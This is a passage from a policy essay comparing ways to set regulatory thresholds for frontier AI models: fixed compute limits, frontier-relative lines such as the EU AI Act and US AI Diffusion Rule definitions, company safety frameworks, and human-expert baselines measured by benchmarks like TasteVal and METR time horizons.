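The voting rule would need more change. Requiring separate majorities of developing and developed countries made sense when both groups used the chemicals. For AI, the more important division is between states with frontier developers and states without them. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority of it would require both, so each could block any adjustment. This veto would make both more likely to join, but it would also make the limit less likely to change when one of them was ahead. Letting the other states outvote them would make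 adjustments easier to pass, but the two would have little reason to accept that rule.

Even a power to adjust only a treaty's compute limit has to cover the rules for counting compute. A distilled model, for example, may fall under the limit or exceed it, depending on whether its teacher's compute counts. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can revise the figure that converts tonnes of a substance into a measure of harm by the same procedure they use to adjust the limits, and an AI treaty would need a similar power. But a change in the counting rules can bring in many more training runs without changing the number that parliaments approved, so the treaty would have to restrict such changes as tightly as changes to the limit.

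A power to adjust only the limits already in a treaty would fail if the danger shifted to something the treaty did not cover. Companies complied with the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs and HCFCs by switching to HFCs, which the treaty did not cover, and the parties could not add HFCs by adjustment. Similarly, if a limit on training compute pushed developers towards smaller training runs and better algorithms, or towards using far more compute when a model runs, the parties could keep lowering the limit and still miss dangerous models. They would then need an amendment, and the one for HFCs took seven years to negotiate.

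## The case for defining the line relative to the most advanced models

A frontier-relative threshold requires only a chosen distance from the leading models, whereas fixed, indexed and delegated thresholds all require somebody to choose a number of operations, dollars or index points. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, or every model within ten points of the best score on a capability index. Regulators still have to find out where the frontier is, but they do not have to predict how it will move. A line ten points below the best score would have kept up when progress accelerated in 2024, while a formula based on the earlier trend would have fallen behind.

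Supporters mainly argue that the newest models carry the least understood risks. When a company finishes a model, hardly anyone has used it. Two years later, millions of people may have used it, researchers may have published ways to misuse it, and companies have had time to guard against them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, relied partly on this reasoning. The Bureau wanted the most advanced models to spread abroad in stages, so that the government could understand each generation's risks and developers could work out protections before those models were widely available.

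A relative line also stops covering companies that have fallen behind. The regulator learns little from a report on an outdated model if customers and criminals can both get a better one elsewhere. A relative line could keep meeting SB 53's two aims, covering the frontier and sparing smaller companies behind it, without any amendment.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act uses a relative definition for its most heavily regulated class of models. Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Recital 111 repeats the definition and justifies it on the grounds that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities.

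Read strictly, this definition covers very few models, because a model slightly worse than every leader does not match any of them. The plural "models" gives a regulator some room, since the Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. If the ten best all counted, a model would only have to match the tenth. The word "recorded" seems to refer to measured results. If so, a model that a company keeps for its own use might not move the line until somebody tests it and records the scores.

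In Prighter's copy of the Act's Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model include state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality (type of input and output, such as text or images). An image generator could therefore count as advanced compared with other image generators, even if it could do nothing else.

Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed applying the definition with a benchmark method that uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique that reduces many scores to one or a few underlying measures of capability. The method places each model on the resulting scale, but a regulator would still have to decide how far below the top a model can be and still "match" it.

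When only a few developers could afford training runs of 10^25 FLOP, the fixed presumption at that level picked out roughly the same models as the definition. Now the two differ in both directions. Most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list could not match today's leading models, so their developers have good grounds for contesting the presumption, and those grounds get stronger whenever a rival releases a better model. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that did match the leading models would meet the definition despite falling below the threshold.

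So the compute number mainly determines which providers must notify the Commission, and the comparison with the most advanced models determines which models belong in the systemic-risk class. This division is sensible, but it means a model that falls well behind the most advanced ones stops posing a "systemic risk" in the Act's sense, even if it can do as much harm as before. This is because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model no longer has. The Commission can still designate it individually if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model in the class.

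### A steadier number of models

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models different thresholds would cover. They projected how much compute developers would spend on training each year up to 2028, and divided it among models of different sizes based on how it was divided in past years. Because the inputs were uncertain, they produced a range of counts.

The median forecast was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP the median was 81, with an interval from 45 to 148. Each year would add more models than the year before. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date would instead cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

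This steadiness follows largely from the forecasting method. If every developer doubles its compute, more models pass a fixed compute threshold, but each model's size relative to the largest stays the same. The forecast therefore holds only if developers keep dividing compute among models much as they did before. If many companies caught up with the leader, a relative line would cover more models. If one company trained a model twenty times larger than any other company's, the line would cover only that model, and every other developer would immediately be exempt.

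The number under supervision at any one time could be smaller still. At Epoch AI's growth rate of five times a year, even the largest model falls below a tenth of the new largest, and so leaves the scope, after about 17 months. A model that starts at a third of the largest leaves after about nine. If 15 models a year entered the scope, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the largest run and the largest, about 11 would be in scope at once. The Commission's evaluation unit, which now has 36 people, would have about three staff for each of those models, compared with nearly five models per staff member if 165 were in scope.

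The number of models above a relative line may also be easier to check, because a line near the frontier excludes most of the models far behind it. Epoch AI warned that its projections probably undercount those models, since developers are less likely to document them publicly.

Anthropic's disclosure changes the inputs to such forecasts. Kaplan said public estimates of Anthropic's compute were too high. If the estimates for every company were too high by a factor of three, and compute grew fivefold a year, the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 would reach the forecast levels about eight months late. The number within a tenth of the largest run would not change, because the error would cancel out. The error would not cancel out if outsiders had overestimated one company's compute and not another's.

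That case matters more in practice. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A relative compute line at a tenth of that, 1.3 × 10^26, would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If the largest run was instead 5 × 10^26, about the size of Grok 4, the line would have been at 5 × 10^25 and might have covered several. Even that lower line would probably have missed some, since many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, according to the disclosure as quoted by backslashN.

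Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why ranking models by training compute has become less reliable. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of that compute. Developers now also improve models through distillation, training data generated by other models, and reasoning training after pretraining, and existing rules often don't count the compute these methods use. A relative line has the same problem if it measures distance from the most advanced models in operations. Kumar and Manning's result is good evidence that a regulator's workload can stay manageable, but a rule that follows the most advanced models has to compare models by their capabilities.

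### The American rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, tried to combine a fixed number with a comparison of capability. Its January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can copy and run the model and more easily remove its safeguards.

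The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies headquartered in the United States or any of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they took certain security measures. The Bureau would refuse applications for most other destinations by default.

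A note to the rule brought in the comparison. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the line was

T = max(10^26, N)

where N is the compute needed to match the best published model. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the fixed number applied. If somebody had later published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the line would have risen to that figure and freed every closed model below it. It could never have fallen below 10^26.

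The Bureau reasoned that a hostile government would not bother to steal a model if it could download a better one. Its comparison with the best published model is narrower than the EU's. That model may be well behind the frontier, but anyone can get it, so it shows what an adversary can already do.

The weakness is that N is ambiguous, because the compute needed to match a model depends on the method. Suppose a published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, but newer methods can match it with 10^26. A company uses those methods to train a better model with 2 × 10^26. The better model is exempt if N is the amount the original developer used, but covered if N is the amount the best current method needs. The Bureau's explanation supports the second reading, since the Bureau promised to exempt only closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. Comparing capability directly would have avoided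 the problem.

Under the rule, a developer in any country could also have raised the line by publishing a powerful model. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares the exemption for published weights to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. But it acknowledges that nobody can control weights effectively after publication, and that constitutional protection for computer code as speech makes it hard for the US government to restrict publication. The Bureau thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

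Nobody found out how well the comparison worked, because the Bureau started to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*). Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes the formal reversal, which came in a new rule on advanced chips on 19 November 2026. In the meantime, the government had put export controls on two individual models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was preparing to lift them by July 2026 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). Controls on named models avoid the difficulties with N, but a company cannot tell in advance whether its next model will be on the list.

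### Weaker safeguards when a rival has none

AI companies have applied the Bureau's reasoning to their own precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If another frontier developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. OpenAI still described its framework as the foundation of its approach in a later document on how it meets new legal requirements.

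OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It may then adjust its requirements only if it announces the change publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information showing that they are.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, but burden legitimate users just as much. This holds if the rival's model is a real substitute. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The least careful company could end up setting the standard for the rest. OpenAI must stay stricter than the rival, but it could still move most of the way towards the rival's level. Several developers could also each conclude, correctly,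 that relaxing their own safeguards adds little risk, although together they add a lot. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

The framework is more careful in defining capability levels, which it measures against fixed baselines. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, the comparison is with OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Because the baselines are fixed, a rival's release cannot change a model's level, only what OpenAI does about the danger. A law could adopt these baselines and omit the exception, or require a company to get a regulator's permission before using the exception.

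### Standards that follow the best performer

Governments have used the leaders in an industry as a benchmark before, usually to make everyone else improve. Japan introduced its Top Runner programme in 1998 to reduce the energy use of cars, refrigerators and other products. Officials identify the most efficient model on the market in each category and base a standard on it, allowing for likely technical progress. Each manufacturer's products must meet the standard on average by a target year, typically three to ten years later. The government expected refrigerators to become about 30 per cent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, and they improved by about 55 per cent.

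The US Clean Air Act has used a similar method for hazardous air pollutants since 1990. In an industry with at least 30 sources of pollution, the standard for existing sources must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent. If the Environmental Protection Agency has data on 100 plants, it averages the best 12. In smaller industries it averages the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

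Both programmes turn a moving comparison into a number that stays fixed for years, so a manufacturer can design a product or a filter to meet it. An AI regulator could likewise measure the frontier on a set date and publish a line that held until the next measurement, though it would have to measure more often. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a line set at a tenth of the largest run will equal only about a fifteenth of the largest run after three months and a fiftieth after a year. A quarterly update would therefore keep most of the benefit of tracking the frontier.

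The comparison with Top Runner is weaker on incentives. A carmaker with the most efficient engine gains from the program because its rivals have to catch up. But an AI developer at the frontier gets extra duties, so it might prefer to understate what its model can do or delay the tests that would show it.

These precedents are better suited to setting safeguards than to deciding which models to regulate. Legislators could choose the models in some other way, then require their developers to protect weights or test for misuse as well as the most careful companies do. The standard would rise whenever one company improved its precautions, the reverse of what happens under OpenAI's clause. But if there were only five frontier developers, the average of the best five would be the average of the whole industry, which would require little of most of them. The rule for new plants, based on the single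 best performer, would be a better precedent to follow.

### When a dangerous model drops out

A relative line can stop covering a model that is as dangerous as ever. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, at 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a law from that month covered every model within ten points of the best score, and the best score rose from 154 by 14 points a year, Gemini 3 Pro would leave the law's scope after about nine months without having changed.

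Suppose that a model with that score can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In the first month, its developer must test it, secure the weights and report misuse. By the tenth month, the developer no longer has to do any of these things because rivals have built better models, even though its own model can still guide a novice through making the pathogen.

The danger may even have grown. OpenAI treats any single test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for using it. More developers will also be able to build an equivalent. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, projected that the cost of training a model at a given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, for example from $100 million to $100,000. A relative line would stop covering that level of capability just as hundreds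 of organisations became able to afford it.

Supporters can reply that criminals will use the better models instead, and that defenders will have them too. This argument depends on who can get the better models. If anyone can download one, the older model adds little danger, which is the case the AI Diffusion Rule addressed. But if leading developers keep their weights secure and block requests about pathogens, a criminal will prefer an older model with no safeguards. The EU's definition compares models only by capability, so the release of a well-guarded model can remove an unguarded one from the class it covers. Defenders may not be able to use their advantage either, since a better model can help design a vaccine, but distributing it still takes time.

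The drop-out problem is least serious for duties meant for learning about new models, because a company that has tested a model thoroughly may have little to gain from testing it again after two years. The problem is most serious for duties that prevent harm, such as securing weights, because they are needed for as long as the model can do the harm.

### Why a prohibition needs an absolute limit

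A purely relative rule cannot prohibit a fixed level of capability, because its limit rises whenever the best model improves. Suppose a treaty bans any model more than five points above the current best. If the best model scores 154, a developer may train one that scores 159, and another may then train one that scores 164. After two more such steps, the best model scores 174, and every developer has obeyed the treaty.

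A ban on the most advanced models themselves would work no better. Once developers withdrew those models, the next best would become the most advanced, and the ban would apply to them. Repeated enough times, this would remove every model, including harmless ones. In practice the parties would stop at some point, and they would need to justify that point by an absolute standard.

Relative rules are better suited to controlling the speed of AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing development by having companies move compute away from research that increases capabilities. In their illustration, that research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. They also consider applying such limits only to frontier companies. This makes sense because companies far behind do not set the pace, and any that caught up with the slowed leaders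 would come under the limits too. But companies would still reach dangerous capabilities, only later.

Supporters of relative lines can answer both problems by adding an absolute floor, a level of capability above which a model stays covered however far it falls behind the leaders. A model would then be covered if it met either test. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a model to meet both the fixed number and the comparison with open models, so progress in open models could only shrink the rule's scope.

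The table shows both versions applied to a relative line ten points below the best score and an absolute line at 150. The best score rises from 154 to 168 over a year.

| Model's score and date | Relative line alone | Law requires both tests | Either test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146, at the start | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| 154, at the start | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 146, a year later | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
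| 154, a year later | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

With the floor, the law still covers the model that scores 154 but not the weaker one. The list of covered models also grows again, since every new model above 150 joins the old ones. Legislators could limit the burden by attaching different duties to each test. Models near the frontier would need extensive evaluation, while older models above the floor would need only the precautions that keep them from people likely to misuse them. A prohibition would have its own absolute limit, set higher than the floor and unaffected by rivals' progress.

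The Clean Air Act contains a version of this arrangement. Within eight years of setting a standard based on the best performers, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider whether the remaining pollution threatens public health, and tighten the standard if necessary to provide an ample margin of safety. Emissions may still be too high even if every plant matches the cleanest. AI raises the same problem, because developers could all be equally careful and still be building something too dangerous, but eight years would be far too long to wait for a review.

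If legislators add a floor to the relative line, they must define danger, which the relative line alone lets them avoid. They could use a fixed score on a capability index. Unlike a compute threshold, it would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but a general score is only indirect evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon or take over a network. A floor based on those abilities would need a test for each one, with a standard of comparison that does not improve as models do.

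## The case for measuring AI against human experts

A human-baseline threshold stays fixed while models improve. It might cover any model that gives a novice the help an expert would, or any that could replace a skilled researcher. Both thresholds directly describe the capabilities people fear. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is only a proxy for those capabilities, and Anthropic's disclosure showed how poorly a proxy can fit after a few years.

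The line also means the same thing however a developer built the model, so algorithmic progress does not make it outdated. In this respect it resembles the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty more than any compute threshold does. A member of parliament can judge whether such a line is sensible without knowing how developers train models.

The drawback of a human baseline, as with a capability index, is that regulators can't apply it until the model exists. They can use it to decide whether a developer may release a model or keep improving it, but a ban on starting a training run would also need some earlier warning sign.

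### What a baseline must specify

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks and agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A phrase like "as good as an expert" does not meet that standard. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises regulators and companies to judge increases in risk against "appropriate base cases" and to leave a margin of safety for errors.

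A law might cover models that can plan a laboratory experiment as well as a skilled biologist. A skilled biologist could be a doctoral student or one of the few people who have done that exact work. The drafters also have to decide how to recruit the biologists and what to pay them, because someone on a flat fee may give up on a problem they would have solved for a bonus. The result of the comparison will depend on whether the biologists can use search engines, colleagues or an AI assistant. It will also depend on the time allowed, since a model that outperforms the biologists over an afternoon may do worse than them over a month.

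Even then, the law has to state whom the model must match. If 20 biologists take the test, a model that beats 11 of them has passed the median but may be far behind the best, and a team of five biologists might beat every individual. The law also has to set rules for the model, such as how many attempts it gets and how much computation it may use on each.

### Frozen and moving baselines

A frozen baseline compares the model with people using the tools available on a stated date, while a moving baseline compares it with people as they work now, including with AI.

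The choice of baseline matters most when capability grows in small steps. Suppose each new model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure by five percentage points, and a law applies to any increase of more than ten. The law applies from the third model onward if the baseline is frozen. If the baseline includes the previous model, the law never applies, even though six releases raise the share by 30 points.

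A moving baseline causes a different problem for a threshold based on whether a model can replace researchers. Researchers with access to a model can give it the whole task, so they should usually do at least as well as the model alone. A law that covered only models that outperform the researchers using them might therefore never apply. Drafters could instead compare models with researchers using the previous year's tools, but the threshold would then rise every year, much like a frontier-relative one.

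A frozen baseline is easier to write into a statute than to test against. For example, to compare a model with the tools of 2021, testers in 2030 would need novices who could read only what was online in 2021 and had learned nothing from AI since. Testing people now and storing the results would be simpler, but the tasks would have to stay secret, or later models might learn the answers in training.

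### What the companies have written

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (last revised in April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) both define some thresholds by comparison with people or with an earlier pace of research.

| Threshold | Comparison | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic technical background who try to create known threats | Frozen at the tools of 2021 |
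| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | Every OpenAI researcher gains a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Frozen at those researchers' work in 2024 |
| OpenAI: Critical, self-improvement | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | Frozen at the pace of 2024 for the second test; no date for the first |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Frozen at the best AI models of 2023 |
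| Anthropic: automated AI research | All of the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times their cost | No date |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Twice the pace of progress | The expected pace, and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly |

These thresholds have different consequences. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in self-improvement, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic lists security and monitoring measures that it plans to take itself. It recommends stricter ones for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own.

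Anthropic's weapons threshold is unusually precise about the people involved. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide. But a trial could hardly recruit enough of those specialists to test the threshold.

The threshold for automated research isn't tied to a fixed date, so it shifts as researchers' jobs change. As Anthropic's researchers hand more of their work to AI agents, meeting the threshold means replacing people who do a different and perhaps smaller job than they did in 2024.

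The hard part of applying the acceleration threshold is choosing the earlier period to compare against. Twice the pace means two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and a year at twice the pace gives an 81-fold gain. The policy's February 2026 version referred to progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in April to clarify that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, and the July version gives no years.

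On Ho and colleagues' scale, the pace of progress roughly doubled in April 2024. OpenAI's baseline year includes both the slower and the faster pace, so five times "2024 progress" could mean either five or ten times the slower pace. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by also requiring that the automation of research plausibly explain much of the acceleration.

The wording had its first serious test in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its central estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, read it as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold.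 Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the company had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same doubling would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold test would apply too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure depends on how long the acceleration must last, which OpenAI gives only as "several months". Seven months at five times the normal pace would bring 35 months of progress, while three months would bring 15. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement and that the company judges its own compliance.

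The post proposes a different red line, also defined by comparison with people. Developers would have to stop when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passed two months, and an independent body would decide when that had happened. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This red line is easier to test than the one proposed in 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, because theirs lacks a baseline. It says that no AI system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, but not what the increase should be measured against.

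### Twenty-four experts and eight tasks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) specifies nearly everything that the company frameworks leave open. It measures experimental research taste, meaning how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The test has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The person or model taking the test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The agent is the same for everyone, so programming skill has little effect on the score.

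The human baselines came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject before starting. The experts and the models had the same limits of 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

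The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs for a given score ÷ chip hours the model needs for the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for one by an expert.

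Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. A legal test of efficiency would therefore show much faster progress than a test of the finished work.

The tasks favour the models in some ways, because each task has a clear score and quick feedback, and none requires the researcher to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had been able to see the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who could not see it.

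### A different comparison, a different verdict

The "best expert attempt" in TasteVal is less demanding than it sounds, because with 24 experts and eight tasks, an average of only three people tried each one. The best of three people drawn at random from a pool is, on average, at about the 75th percentile of that pool. Reaching the 95th would take 19 people per task. Measured against an expert twice as efficient as the present baseline, Opus 5.5's multiplier would fall to about 1.15. An expert four times as efficient as the baseline would be well ahead of Opus 5.5.

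Changing the baseline in this way would alter a particular model's legal status but might not long delay the date when the best model passes the baseline. At the current trend, doubling the baseline delays that date by about three months.

Other choices make the models look worse than they might be in practice. TasteVal compares the best human attempt with the average of six attempts by the model, but a company could run the model many times and keep the best result. For the cost of one expert attempt, the company could pay for about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5.

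A test of a related skill produced the opposite result. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. They estimated that a human researcher would score 77 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model they tested, scored 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. At its lowest reasoning-effort setting, it scored 48.

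TasteVal scores models against the results of experiments, so a model can score higher than every expert. TASTE uses experts' preferences as the right answers, which means a model would lose marks for spotting a good proposal that the experts had underrated. A threshold that uses expert opinion as the answer key can show that a model has reached human level, but cannot reliably show that the model has exceeded that level.

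The required success rate also matters, and METR's usual time horizon sets it at 50 per cent. If people finish only 30 per cent of tasks of some length, a model that finishes 40 per cent fails METR's test even though it beats them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared models' success rates with those of METR's own human testers, and found that the horizon measured this way had grown much more steeply than METR's.

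### Tasks too long to time

Comparing AI with human experts by working time requires people to do the tasks. According to Understanding AI, METR's tasks originally ranged from questions that take a programmer a few seconds to problems that take many hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. A two-month red line, about 350 hours of work, is more than 40 times as long as eight hours.

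METR's November 2026 update added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and that METR had to estimate how long. The human baseline is therefore partly an estimate. Among models released since 2024, time horizons have doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would change the date when a model crosses a threshold by about four months.

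The update also included tasks that a computer cannot easily mark. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgement that a "replaces a skilled researcher" threshold refers to. But they are hard to turn into a legal test because they depend on the opinions of a small group of people at one organisation.

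Even tasks that a computer can grade may overstate AI models' abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that AI agents score substantially lower when people grade the whole result.

Outside testers also get little time. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days and five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. A regulator that wanted such a check would need earlier access, or human results it had collected in advance.

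### Cost, small samples and superhuman models

Expert comparisons are expensive, but a frontier developer can afford them. At TasteVal's average cost, one attempt by each of the 24 experts costs about $220,000. Collecting 19 attempts per task would cost about $1.4 million, less than a tenth of the roughly $16 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Finding willing experts is harder than paying them, because many now use AI every day and may refuse to work for a week without it.

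An uplift trial is the natural way to test a threshold based on how much a model helps novices. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model, then compare how many succeed. If the model raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. For biological weapons, participants would have to work on a harmless substitute, so the evidence would still be indirect.

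With smaller samples, whether a law covers a model often depends on the burden of proof. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven TasteVal tasks it did not refuse, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. It would be exempt from a law that covered only models that testers had shown to be better than the expert baseline. A law that covered every model that might be better would include both Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78.

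Companies already face this choice. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it wanted. OpenAI has announced, based partly on expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

A regulator could register the human baseline before the model existed, so that a company could not reject the experts as too weak after seeing its model beat them. The regulator would publish how it would choose the experts, which tools and time limits they would have, and what would follow from an inconclusive result. It could keep the tasks secret and deposit them with an independent body.

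Models may eventually outperform every available expert. TasteVal already has a version of this problem, because its multiplier does not reflect how far a model's score exceeds the experts' best. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result back into human units. The problem hardly matters for a single threshold, since a regulator needs to know only that a model has crossed it. A threshold based on what novices can do with a model's help would also remain usable, because the test measures the novices' achievements rather than what the model could do alone.

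The problem does arise for any threshold set above the best individual. Comparing the model with a team extends the scale, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses the company's entire research staff. But giving a model and several hundred researchers the same project would be very expensive and produce only one result. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also track the pace of progress, which reflects everyone's combined work. OpenAI calls its version a lagging indicator, and a prohibition that relied on it would take effect only after several months of the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

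## Can outsiders tell where the frontier is?

A company can apply a fixed compute threshold using only its own records, and testers can compare a model with human experts without knowing what any other model can do. Indexed and frontier-relative thresholds require somebody outside the companies to measure how capable the best models are, or how fast methods are improving, and publish a figure that determines everyone's duties. Companies and states keep most of that information secret.

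An error in estimating the frontier affects developers who did not cause it. Suppose a law covers every model within ten points of the best score on a capability index. The best known model scores 160, so the regulator sets the threshold at 150. If one company has an unreleased model that scores 170, the threshold should be 160, and developers whose best models score between 150 and 160 have duties the law did not intend for them. A regulator with delegated power can at least allow for such uncertainty when it chooses a number, whereas a formula uses the best known score without adjustment.

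### Four measures

Regulators could try to locate the frontier with any of four measures.

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The scale of a training run | The developer; outsiders make estimates | Better methods raise capability without more compute |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before later training | The developer | It misses later training, and companies calculate it differently |
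| Capability index | Performance on many benchmarks | Anyone who can use the model, but only the developer before release | Benchmarks become too easy, and nobody has a benchmark for some abilities |
| Speed-up of AI research | How much faster models improve than they used to | The developer | The answer depends on the earlier period and on what else changed |

Outsiders can estimate training compute better than the other inputs to AI development, but Anthropic's disclosure in December showed that they had typically overestimated the company's figures. Loss has the advantage of also reflecting improvements in training data and model design, but until late 2026 hardly anyone outside a company could see it.

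### OpenAI publishes its loss

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wanted companies to use loss to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. He admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

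Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text that the model has not seen, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign:

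L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If the model gave every correct token a probability of 40 per cent, the loss would be 0.92, and at 50 per cent it would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

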